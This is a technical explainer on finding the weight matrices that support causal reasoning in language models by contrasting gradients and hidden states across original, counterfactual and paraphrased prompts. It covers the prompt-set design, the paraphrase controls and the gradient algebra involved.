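# Finding the weight matrices behind causal reasoning in language models by comparing original, counterfactual and paraphrased prompts

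## What it means to locate causal reasoning in a model's weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in hundreds of tables called weight matrices. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside such networks, and one of its oldest projects is to work out what each part does. Locating causal reasoning in the weights means identifying the matrices a model depends on when it answers questions about causes and effects. One way to look for them is to compare what happens inside the network when it processes an original prompt, a version with changed causal content, and a version with only the wording changed.

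### Causal reasoning and its three levels

Causal reasoning here means answering questions about what causes what, what an action would bring about, or what would have happened otherwise. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) arranges such questions in a three-level hierarchy according to the information needed to answer them. The lowest level is association, which covers questions such as "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" These have the form P(y | x), the probability of y given that we have observed x. The next level is intervention, which covers questions such as "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that somebody set x to its value rather than just observing it. The highest level is counterfactuals, which are questions about a past that did not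 happen, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Pearl writes this as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred had x been the case, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

Information from a lower level cannot, on its own, answer a question from a higher one. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person who sees the lights on in a house infers that someone is home, but would not infer this after switching the lights on themselves. Even unlimited records of lights and occupants cannot show what switching on the lights would do without an assumption about which causes which. Experiments cannot, on their own, answer counterfactual questions either, because nobody can rerun the same week for the same patients without the drug they received. Counterfactuals also require a decision about what to hold fixed. Suppose a fire starts in a barn,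 the sprinklers come on and the barn survives. To judge what would have happened with broken sprinklers, a person keeps the fire and removes the water. Someone who only noticed that the sprinklers were dry could reasonably conclude that there had been no fire.

A small example will serve throughout:

> Only opening the valve fills the tank, and only a full tank trips the alarm. The valve was opened. Did the alarm ring?

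The story is meant to imply that only opening the valve fills the tank and only a full tank sets off the alarm, so the answer is yes. Reaching it takes two steps along the causal chain valve → tank → alarm. Nothing else in the story influences both the valve and the alarm, so seeing the valve open and opening it oneself lead to the same prediction, and the question could belong to either of Pearl's two lower levels. The two levels differ when we infer a cause from its effect. A full tank is normally evidence that somebody opened the valve, but it is not if an engineer overrode the usual mechanism and filled the tank by hand.

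Whether causal reasoning is one ability or several matters for locating it in a model's weights. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, built a test from 4,145 short passages, each with one question per level, so that differences between levels cannot come from differences between stories. They adapted the levels to text, and their lowest level concerns a cause that the passage states or implies, which is more than a statistical association. Without worked examples, GPT-5 correctly answered 93.0% of the questions at that level, 82.2% of those about interventions and 72.1% of those about counterfactuals. The falling scores are a reason not to assume that matrices found with one kind of question serve the others, though they do not prove that the levels rely on different matrices, since harder questions lower scores either way.

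A prior worry is that a model may answer causal questions correctly without reasoning causally. CLadder, a widely used test, generates yes/no questions on all three levels and computes their answers. *CRAwDAD* (2025) gives a typical pair: whether students who drink coffee tend to have better test scores, and whether making students drink coffee before an exam would improve their scores. Current reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, both of which a formal solution needs, and five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities that the calculation requires, accuracy dropped further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a similar test from a different group, the leading models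 scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably picked up regularities of the CLadder generator from their training data. Many questions, for example, can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities. They cannot inspect the training data, and one of their results fits this explanation less well. A simple classifier that they trained on surface features of CLadder questions reached 79.1% on CounterBench, far above the language models. But if a model does answer by a shortcut, even a sound search for the matrices behind its causal reasoning will find the ones that carry the shortcut.

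### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of, typically, several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector h that comes in. Each computes an update and adds it:

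h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

This running sum is the residual stream, and the vector that it holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress what follows from the addition: the hidden state at any depth equals the initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far, so researchers can ask what each block contributed. (The formulas omit a normalisation step that rescales the vectors, as most treatments do.)

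Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head uses its own slice of four matrices. The query and key matrices turn hidden states into shorter vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, after scaling and normalisation, determines how much the first token takes from the second. The value matrix determines what it takes, and the output matrix converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. For the token at position t, the update from one head is

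update_t = Σₛ a(t,s) · hₛ · W_value · W_output

where the weights a(t,s) come from the queries and keys, sum to 1, and are zero for any token s that comes later than t. In the valve example, attention is the only route by which the word "opened" can affect the hidden state at the final question mark, where the model produces its answer.

The MLP block works on each token separately. Most recent models use a gated form with three matrices, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write in essentially this way:

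MLP(h) = (SiLU(h · W_gate) ⊙ (h · W_up)) · W_down

The gate and up matrices each expand the hidden state into a longer vector. SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and pushes large negative ones towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so the gate vector controls how much of each entry in the up vector passes through. The down matrix returns the product to the width of the stream. That makes seven weight matrices per layer, or 224 in a model with 32 layers, for the method to search.

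### Gradients and directions

The weights are the same for every prompt, so a comparison between prompts has to use quantities that vary with the prompt. Hidden states and gradients are two that are readily available.

A gradient needs an output score to start from. After the last layer the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number, its logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. For the valve question a natural score F is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The gradient of F with respect to a weight matrix W is a table of the same shape as W, whose entry in row i and column j is ∂F/∂Wᵢⱼ: how much F would change, per unit, if that one weight changed very slightly. For a small change ΔW to the whole matrix,

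F(W + ΔW) − F(W) ≈ Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂Wᵢⱼ) · ΔWᵢⱼ

A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, produces the gradients for all the matrices. This makes it practical for the method to consider every matrix in the model.

It helps to know what goes into such a gradient. If xₜ is the input to the matrix at token t (a row of numbers), and δₜ is the sensitivity of F to the matrix's output at that token, then

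∂F/∂W = Σₜ xₜᵀ δₜ

The first factor depends on everything earlier in the network, and the second on everything later. A matrix's gradient can therefore change between two prompts because of changes elsewhere in the network, even if the matrix itself plays no special role. Gradients are also local, meaning that they describe the effects of very small changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that later computation can offset the effect of a component that looks important by its gradient. They rate the causal strength of gradient evidence as moderate, below that of experiments that alter a component and observe the output.

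To compare two hidden states, or two gradients, one needs a measure of how alike they are. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A gradient is a table, but the same formula applies once its rows are written end to end as a single vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a gradient and another ten times as large have a similarity of 1.

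### Two senses of "causal"

The word "causal" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. Causal reasoning is reasoning about causes and effects in the world, or in a situation the prompt describes, such as a system of valves and tanks. The causal effect of a component is how much the network's output would change if we changed that component. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the standard measure, the indirect effect, as the output score in a normal run minus the score in a run where the experimenter sets the component to some other value. Ablation and activation patching are two ways of choosing that value. The definition doesn't depend on what the prompt is about, so one can also measure an attention head's indirect effect on rhyming.

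A component can therefore have a large causal effect on the answer to a causal question without doing any causal reasoning. For example, an MLP block near the end of the network might only turn a decision made in earlier layers into the word "Yes". Disabling it would make the model fail the valve question, but also "Is Paris in France?". Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler version of this problem in *Weight Patching*, where a module may matter because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier modules whose weights contain the ability itself. In their study of instruction following, the candidate sources were in shallow layers, and the components that gathered and routed the signal were in the middle layers.

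Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that Pearl's levels also apply to research on models, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If the hidden states at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that is an association. If researchers overwrite those states and the refusals change, they have evidence of an effect for the prompts they tried, but not yet grounds to say they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Comparing hidden states between an original and an edited prompt falls somewhere between these cases. The experimenter has intervened on the prompt, so a difference in the hidden state is an effect of the edit. But nobody has intervened on the hidden state itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether that difference affects the answer.

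### The idea of the method and the assumption behind it

The method assumes that a part of the model that serves causal reasoning should respond to changes in a prompt's causal content but not to changes in its wording. Editing the valve question to change what causes what, or what happened, should shift the gradients and hidden states related to the causal chain, while paraphrasing the question should leave them roughly the same. For each matrix or layer, the method measures the distance from the original prompt to the counterfactual prompt, subtracts the distance from the original to the paraphrased prompt, and ranks the candidates by the result, called the contrast score. A counterfactual prompt here is any prompt with edited causal content, and its question can belong to any of Pearl's levels. The subtraction is meant to remove sensitivity to phrasing, but it does not remove sensitivity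 to the answer, so the imagined block that writes "Yes" would respond to any edit that changes the answer to "No".

Locating causal reasoning in a model's weights assumes that the ability is implemented in a few matrices rather than spread across the network. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list local implementation among the assumptions that interpretability papers tend to leave unstated. None of the ten papers they read closely had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, but they chose the ten deliberately, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

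The assumption has some support in work, reviewed by Barez and colleagues, that traces factual associations largely to MLP blocks. But they also warn that transformers usually have more capacity than they need, so the same information can exist in several places, and a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that attempts to pin a concept to one part of a network will typically fail because networks represent many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which edits to 16 attention heads seemed to give very strong evidence that truthfulness was located there, but the localisation was wrong.

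A whole matrix is a coarse unit. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million entries, and it would be surprising if they all served a single purpose. The search needs only the weaker assumption that some matrices contribute much more to causal reasoning than most others do. That assumption could still be false for a given model, and the ranking alone wouldn't show it, because any list of 224 scores has a top ten.

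## Writing the original, counterfactual and paraphrased prompts

The method starts from a set of causal questions, each written in several versions. A version can differ from the original in ways its writer didn't intend, and these differences will affect the gradients and hidden states along with the intended one. Most of the work in writing the prompts goes into separating the intended differences from the unintended ones.

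### The paraphrase as a control

Suppose a researcher changes "The valve was opened" to "The valve stayed shut" and finds that the hidden states at layer 14 change a lot. The edit changed both the event and the wording, and a model might respond to the new words even in a prompt with no causal question. Causal content reaches the model only as words, so any change to the content also changes the wording. The counterfactual prompt alone therefore can't show whether the content or the wording changed the hidden states.

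Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that changes the variable of interest along with something else. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence in each description, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first does not by itself show that the model is sensitive to gender.

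They also repeated an earlier study that reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. They used 100 patient descriptions and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of three triage questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama models and five measures of change. The edit had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase in only five tests, all with "colorful" language in the smaller model. Running the same prompt several times was not a sufficient baseline. The effect exceeded the model's random variation between runs in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

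A baseline this strict might hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues tested it on a case where they knew there was one. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the paraphrase rate. The comparison also detected a small bias in guessing professions from biographies. Swapping the gender to female lowered the odds of "professor" against "nurse" but changed very few answers. The null results in the medical data are weaker evidence, since a test on 100 descriptions could easily miss an effect of that size.

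For each prompt, their main test uses the quantity

Δ = d(original, edited) − d(original, paraphrased)

where d measures how far apart the model's output probabilities are. The contrast score has the same form, with gradients or hidden states in place of output probabilities. Their experiments don't show how large the effect of wording is inside a model, but they do show that it can match the effect of an edit to content by the time it reaches the answer.

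### Why three prompts are not enough

Subtracting the paraphrase still leaves sensitivity to the answer in the score, because a typical counterfactual prompt changes the correct answer along with the causal content, and a paraphrase changes neither. Separating the two takes a two-by-two design, with content changed or unchanged and the answer changed or unchanged. For the valve story the versions could be:

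| Version | Text | Causal content | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Only opening the valve fills the tank, and only a full tank trips the alarm. The valve was opened. Did the alarm ring? | – | Yes |
| Content and answer | As the original, but ending: Suppose the valve had stayed shut. Would the alarm have rung? | Changed | No |
| Answer only | As the original, but ending: Did the alarm stay silent? | Same | No |
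| Content only | Only opening the valve fills the tank, and only opening the valve trips the alarm. The valve was opened. Did the alarm ring? | Changed | Yes |
| Neither | Only opening the valve fills the tank, and only a full tank triggers the alarm. The valve was opened. Did the alarm sound? | Same | Yes |

In the content-only version the valve trips the alarm directly, and the tank no longer plays any part in it. For a given matrix, let d_both, d_answer, d_content and d_neither be the distances from the original to the four other versions. Then

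content effect = ½ [(d_both − d_answer) + (d_content − d_neither)]

answer effect = ½ [(d_both − d_content) + (d_answer − d_neither)]

Suppose two matrices both have d_both = 0.40 and d_neither = 0.10. Three prompts would give each a contrast score of 0.30. If the first has d_answer = 0.12 and d_content = 0.38, its content effect is 0.28 and its answer effect is 0.02. If the second has these two distances swapped, its content effect is 0.02 and its answer effect is 0.28, so it doesn't belong on the list. The formulas assume that the effects of separate changes roughly add up, but distances often don't. For example, two perpendicular shifts of 0.3 and 0.4 produce a combined shift of 0.5, not 0.7.

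Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate things inside models. For multiple-choice questions, they wrote counterfactual prompts that move the correct answer to another position, change the letters that label the options, or do both. Varying the two together lets them distinguish a component that holds the position from one that holds the letter. They also warn that the counterfactual largely defines the task under study. For example, one of their tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment studies how the model prefers the correct name to a random name, rather than how it produces the correct name.

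Even when the model's answer is held fixed, the original and counterfactual prompts can differ in more than one relevant way. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment on how models explain their answers, in which the prompt contains an expert's opinion in favour of a wrong option. The counterfactual prompt moves that opinion to another wrong option while the model's answer stays the same. This changes which option the expert names, and also whether the expert agrees with the model's answer. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, so the paper does not claim that its effects depend on which option the expert named.

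The valve prompts have similar faults. "Did the alarm stay silent?" changes the answer by reversing the question, so its distance includes the effect of that reversal on the model. The content-only version shortens the causal chain from two steps to one, and a model could answer "Yes" based only on the statement that somebody opened the valve. A low content effect might then mean only that the model did not process the change in structure.

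One remedy is to cross two small edits: the valve was opened or stayed shut, and the question asks whether the alarm rang or stayed silent. The answers are "Yes" for opened and rang, "No" for shut and rang, "No" for opened and silent, and "Yes" for shut and silent. Each edit now appears once with a changed answer and once with the original answer. If the effects add up, then

content effect = ½ [d(shut, rang) + d(shut, silent) − d(opened, silent) − d_neither]

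and the effects of the reversed question and of the changed answer cancel out. The crossed set covers what happened in the story, though, and leaves out what causes what, so it complements the edit to the causal structure without replacing it.

Using "Suppose" also moves the question to Pearl's counterfactual level and adds words that the original lacks. A possible control comes from *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which has a model answer a question, answer again after a change, and answer a third time after a second change that undoes the first. It counts the model as consistent if the first and last answers agree. For the valve story, one could write "Suppose the valve had stayed shut. Now suppose instead that it had been opened after all." This keeps the hypothetical wording and restores the original content and answer. But following the two suppositions may itself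 take causal reasoning, so this isn't a pure control for wording.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) provides a larger set of questions that keep the same events but change the answer. The questions are based on triples of events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. One question asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and another asks whether the monsoon causes both (yes). The two questions look alike, so a model that relied on topic alone would give them the same answer.

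This pairing alone would leave a shortcut, since one question form would always go with "No" and the other with "Yes". Wang and colleagues therefore added an equal number of triples with a different causal structure, which reverses the answers to the two forms. In one of these, typing practice raises typing speed, and the city's budget week causes neither. They also wrote half of the pairs as questions and half as statements to judge, and replaced events that appeared too often alongside one answer or in one category. A set of valve-style prompts needs the same balancing, because otherwise a matrix that encodes "stories about alarms usually end in Yes" could score highly.

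Wang and colleagues put one question of each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three such collections. Training on the answers alone barely changed accuracy, which went from 52.9% to 52.4% where two events shared a cause, from 61.2% to 63.9% for causal chains, and from 62.9% to 65.5% where two causes shared an effect. Training on written reasoning steps as well as answers raised accuracy to 89.2%, 69.0% and 85.6%, respectively.

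They read the low scores as a sign that the model was matching on meaning and ignoring causal structure. The scores don't fully support this, because a model that copied the answer of the most similar training question would get nearly every test question wrong, and these models scored at chance or above. The experiment does show that this model didn't learn the distinction from answers alone.

The CausalFlip pairs come closest to the answer-only version for locating matrices. The two questions in each pair involve the same events and causal relations but have different answers. However, they ask about different relations, so comparing the two would also pick up matrices that respond to what the question asks.

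### Edits that should change nothing

The paraphrased prompt should keep the content and answer of the original. Two studies show how much edits that nominally meet this condition can affect a model.

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced the variable names in CLadder questions with symbols, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" X₂. The stated probabilities and causal relations did not change, so a model that reasoned from them should give the same answers. They tested five models with between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters on 1,500 questions, 500 from each of Pearl's three levels. On questions about interventions, mean accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, from 61.8% to 54.2%. It fell by 2.7 points on counterfactual questions and rose by 0.4 points on questions about association. Nine larger models lost an average of 6.7 points on the intervention questions.

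Yu and Zhou conclude that much of the measured accuracy comes from familiar words and what models have memorised about them. The results by topic fit this conclusion, as the gap on intervention questions was 21.3 points for stories about vaccines, where a model has plenty to remember, but reversed for stories about water. They also point to CLadder's questions with made-up words, on which the replacement made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the five models gave nearly the same answer every time and the other three scored near chance, so there was little accuracy to lose. The same applies to the association questions, where accuracy was 50.8% before any replacement.

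The replacement was also imperfect. In one of their examples, the premises still contain "drink coffee" while the question contains "X₂ coffee", because only the form "drinking" was on the list of names. In another, as printed, "freckles" becomes X₃ in the premises and X₂ in the question, which changes the question's meaning. Yu and Zhou mention the ungrammatical phrases and argue that they cannot explain the overall pattern, but some of the gap may still come from questions that the replacement damaged.

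Either way, renaming the variables makes a poor paraphrase for this method. It is more useful as an extra version next to the ordinary paraphrase: a matrix that responds as strongly to new names as to new causes may be carrying associations with familiar words. (Whether renaming makes a model lose the content, or only read it out differently, is the question behind *Vernier* (2026).)

Milder edits can be disruptive too. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of original and variant problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They swapped the characters' names in 341 pairs and rewrote numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5", in the other 336. They counted a flip when a model solved the original but failed the variant.

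| Model | All pairs | Names swapped | Numbers reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Han and colleagues converted the hidden state after each layer into a prediction of the next token, and noted the first layer at which the original and the variant gave different predictions. In Mistral-7B, this was layer 9.1 on average for problems that flipped and 11.6 for those that didn't. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. For 60 flipped problems per model, they also copied hidden states from the original run into the run on the variant. Copying at a single layer could restore the right answer for 43 problems in Llama-3-8B, three in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

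The study used mathematics problems and fairly small models, and it has no comparison with edits that change the meaning. Still, it raises a difficulty for the two-by-two design, which sorts prompts by their correct answers, whereas gradients and hidden states depend on what the model actually does. If a paraphrase changes the model's answer from "Yes" to "No", the design puts it in the "neither" row, but it would be in the "answer only" row if sorted by the model's answers. Researchers therefore have to record the model's answer to every version as well as the correct one.

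### The size and place of the edit

Models change their answers more often when an edit changes more of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters changed its advice on whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they changed 60%. On e-CARE, a test of everyday causal knowledge, Yu and Zhou found that the share of correct answers that flipped rose from 20.9% when they replaced at most two nouns in an item to 36.9% when they replaced eight or more.

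The paraphrase should therefore change about as much text as the counterfactual. Changing "was opened" to "stayed shut" affects two of the 23 words in the valve question. A paraphrase that rewrites half the question would produce a larger shift from wording alone, and subtracting that shift could push the score of a matrix used in causal reasoning below zero. If the paraphrase changes too little, some sensitivity to wording remains in the score. Yang and colleagues asked a language model for paraphrases whose share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target, with up to 50 attempts each. The "neither" version in the valve table replaces "trips" with "triggers" and "ring" with "sound", which matches the two-word edit. It would change too little to match the version with "Suppose", which is 30 words long.

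The kind of edit used as a control matters, even when its size matches that of the counterfactual edit. *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) compared paraphrases and synonyms with changes to formatting and order, using ten models and about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. At similar severity, paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer more often than formatting and order changes did, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Extra line breaks would therefore be too weak a control for an edit that replaces words.

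Prompt length matters because a matrix's gradient is a sum over tokens, so a longer prompt adds terms to it. Comparing hidden states also requires matching the tokens in one version to those in the other. The simplest approach is to swap words that are one token each and to end every version with the same words, such as an instruction to answer yes or no. Mueller and colleagues made sure that every name in their sentence-completion task was a single token for all the models they tested. If the counterfactual has to be longer, the control can be longer too. Yang and colleagues tried this in a second baseline, which opened with an irrelevant sentence about a family member who came along to the appointment.

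### Checking the paraphrases

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and Yang and colleagues caution that these may not fully preserve meaning. In their tests, these errors make the baseline larger and the conclusions more cautious. But in a search for matrices, they lower the contrast scores of the matrices it is meant to find, because a paraphrase with altered causal content will affect those matrices too.

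Causal stories are easy to damage in this way. Rewording "Only opening the valve fills the tank" as "The tank fills only if somebody opens the valve" changes the meaning. The new sentence still says that the tank cannot fill unless the valve is opened, but it no longer implies that opening the valve is enough, so "Yes" does not follow. The change is subtle, and a second language model asked to approve the paraphrase may well miss it, particularly if it is related to the model that wrote it. For questions built from an explicit causal graph, it is safer to have people who haven't seen the original write down the graph and the answer from the paraphrase alone, and to discard the item if either differs from the original. Han and colleagues discarded pairs in which an edit made the problem ambiguous, even though their edits were far simpler than rewriting a causal story.

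### Which questions to keep

We can learn little about how a model reasons from its gradients on a question it cannot answer. In the part of their benchmark on locating specific variables, Mueller and colleagues therefore drop every example that the model gets wrong in either the original or a counterfactual version.

With yes/no questions, many stories can pass this filter by luck. Suppose a model can work out 100 of 1,000 stories and guesses at random on the rest. It will guess all four crossed versions correctly for about one in 16 of the other 900, or 56 stories, which is more than a third of the 156 that pass. Requiring a clear margin between the logits of "Yes" and "No" in each version would remove some of these lucky passes, but not questions that the model answers by a reliable shortcut of the kind that Clarke and colleagues suspected in CLadder.

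Filtering also gives each model its own set of questions. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) kept only prompts on which a model behaved in one of two expected ways, leaving 4,329 for GPT-2 small, 8,145 for Pythia 6.9B and 9,447 for Llama 3.1 8B. A difference between two models' rankings may then come from the difference in questions. Using only the questions that all the models pass avoids this, but leaves a smaller and easier set. It also helps to compute the ranking once without the filter, to check whether the same matrices rank highest.

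### How many templates and topics

Most prompt sets come from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names and events. The evidence on how much the choice of template matters is about circuits, the sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that different templates triggered circuits with little overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar result for the Mary and John task, where templates fall into families with systematically different circuits. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives a case from that task in which the circuit found from a prompt failed to reproduce the model's performance on that prompt, but circuits found from some of its paraphrases succeeded.

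*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found circuits to be more stable in newer models that rate texts. For Qwen2.5-7B on one task, the circuits found with the original and reworded instructions had a 74.9% overlap in connections. The overlap was 65–70% between circuits found from two halves of the same data, and would be under 5% by chance. Renaming the labels in addition to rewording the instruction changed more of the connections. However, the instruction was only part of the prompt, and the valve templates would vary the story itself, so the results for GPT-2 small are the safer guide to how many templates to write.

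No study has established how many paraphrases to use. Mueller and colleagues used six templates for each arithmetic problem. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions per task with five paraphrases each, and averaged the gradients over the paraphrases. Averaging over M paraphrases reduces the wording-specific part of the gradient to 1/√M of its size, so five leave about 45% of it and twenty about 22%. This holds only if the paraphrases vary independently, and twenty rewordings by the same language model tend to resemble one another.

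Topics need the same variety, given how much Yu and Zhou's gap differed between vaccines and water. A sensible set would mix stories where common knowledge supports the answer, stories where it contradicts the answer, and invented stories that common knowledge doesn't cover. Researchers should set aside whole templates and topics before computing any scores. Otherwise the later interventions will run on the same sentence frames that produced the ranking, and a matrix that responds to those frames will pass the test.

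## Comparing the gradients of each weight matrix

Once the prompts are ready, the gradient comparison turns them into one number for each weight matrix. It takes four steps:

1. Choose an output score F, a single number that depends on the logits at the last token of the prompt.
2. Run the original prompt forward through the model to get F, then backward to get the gradient ∂F/∂W of every weight matrix W. The weights themselves don't change.
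3. Do the same for the counterfactual and paraphrased prompts.
4. For each matrix, compute the contrast score from the distances between these gradients.

With G_o, G_c and G_p for the three gradients of one matrix,

contrast(W) = dist(G_o, G_c) − dist(G_o, G_p)

One possible distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two tables when their rows are written end to end:

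‖G − G′‖ = √( Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − G′ᵢⱼ)² )

Another measure is the cosine distance, 1 − cos(G, G′), which ranges from 0 for gradients in the same direction to 2 for gradients in opposite directions. The choice of score in step 1 matters more than the choice of distance.

### The two factors in a gradient

At one token, the gradient of a matrix is xᵀδ, where x is the matrix's input and δ, also called the backward error, is the sensitivity of F to the matrix's output. This is an outer product, so the entry in row i and column j is xᵢδⱼ.

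Suppose a second prompt gives the input x′ and the error δ′. The dot product of the two gradients is then

G · G′ = Σᵢⱼ (xᵢδⱼ)(x′ᵢδ′ⱼ) = (x · x′)(δ · δ′)

The length of G is ‖x‖‖δ‖, and dividing by the two lengths gives

cos(G, G′) = cos(x, x′) · cos(δ, δ′)

If the inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and the errors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the cosine similarity of the gradients is the product, 0.48. *SpatialPC* (2026) uses a special case of this rule in a proof about training, in which two gradients share one factor and their cosine similarity therefore equals that of their other factors.

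A matrix's own weights affect the two factors only by changing what later layers compute. The query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive the same input, as do the gate and up matrices, so at a single token, differences in score within each group come only from the backward errors.

### Summing over tokens

A prompt has many tokens, and the gradient is the sum of their outer products. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, show that a prompt of n tokens therefore gives a gradient of rank n at most, which means that n pairs of vectors describe it completely. In the MLP block of the last layer, only the final token can affect the score, so the rank is one and the product formula is exact. In earlier layers the dot product becomes

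G · G′ = Σₛ Σₜ (xₛ · x′ₜ)(δₛ · δ′ₜ)

where s runs over the tokens of one prompt and t over those of the other. Every token in the first prompt meets every token in the second, so the researcher doesn't need to match them up.

The position of an edit matters because the gradient is a sum over tokens. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so tokens before the edit have the same inputs in both versions at every layer, though their backward errors can still change because later tokens attend to them. In the valve question, changing "was opened" to "stayed shut" leaves the inputs for the first 17 of 23 words unchanged. A paraphrase that replaces "trips" with "triggers" leaves only the first 12 unchanged. The earlier edit can change the inputs of more tokens, so a paraphrase should match the counterfactual in position as well as size.

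Averaging the inputs and the errors first simplifies the sum, but gives only an approximation. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) prove that for the output layer the dot product is roughly the comparison of the average inputs multiplied by the comparison of the average errors, plus corrections that grow as the errors vary more between tokens. These corrections can make up the whole dot product. Suppose the first token has input (1, 0) and error (1, 0), and the second has input (0, 1) and error (−1, 0). The average error is zero, so the product of the averaged comparisons is also zero, even though the gradient is nonzero.

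Zheng and colleagues also offer some evidence that gradient directions vary with how a model solves a problem. They compared correct solutions to mathematics problems with an expert's solution, using the output layer's errors multiplied by its activations. On six problems with clearly different solution methods, solutions that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45 to the expert's solution, compared with 0.13 for the others. But solutions that share a method also tend to share symbols and phrases, so the difference could partly reflect wording.

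### When the correct answer flips

The loss, −log p(correct answer), is a bad choice of F here, although it is the usual choice in training. Katz and colleagues explain that the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is p − 1 for the correct token and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gives that token.

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, and that the model completely ignores the change from an opened valve to a shut one. It gives probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) for both prompts, and the input x to the output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into logits, is identical. Only the correct answer differs:

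| Prompt | Probabilities (Yes, No) | Correct answer | Error at the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, 0.2) | Yes | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| Counterfactual | (0.8, 0.2) | No | (0.8, −0.8) |
| Paraphrase | (0.8, 0.2) | Yes | (−0.2, 0.2) |

The first two errors point in opposite directions, so the cosine similarity of the gradients is 1 × (−1) = −1 and the distance between them is 2. The distance to the paraphrase's gradient is 0. The model gets a contrast score of 2, the highest possible, even though it did not respond to the edit.

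A model that does respond to the edit gets a lower score. If it gives (0.2, 0.8) for the counterfactual, the error is (0.2, −0.2), which still points the opposite way from the error on the original prompt. But its final hidden state has changed. If cos(x, x′) is 0.7, the gradients have a cosine similarity of −0.7 and the distance falls to 1.7. The Frobenius norm has the same fault. With x held fixed, the difference between the errors has a length of 1.41 for the model that ignored the edit and 0.57 for the one that answered correctly.

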